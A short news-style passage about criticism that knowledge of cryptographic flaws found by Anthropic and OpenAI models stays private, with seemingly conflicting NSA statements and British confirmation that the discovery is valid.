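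Critics object to who holds the secret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warned that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Official statements also seemed to conflict. On December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while its joint statement with two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both may be true, since a weakness can be serious without being easy to use yet, but a company deciding how much to spend on new encryption cannot check whether they are. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans briefed, has at least confirmed that the discovery is new and valid (The Record, December 2026).
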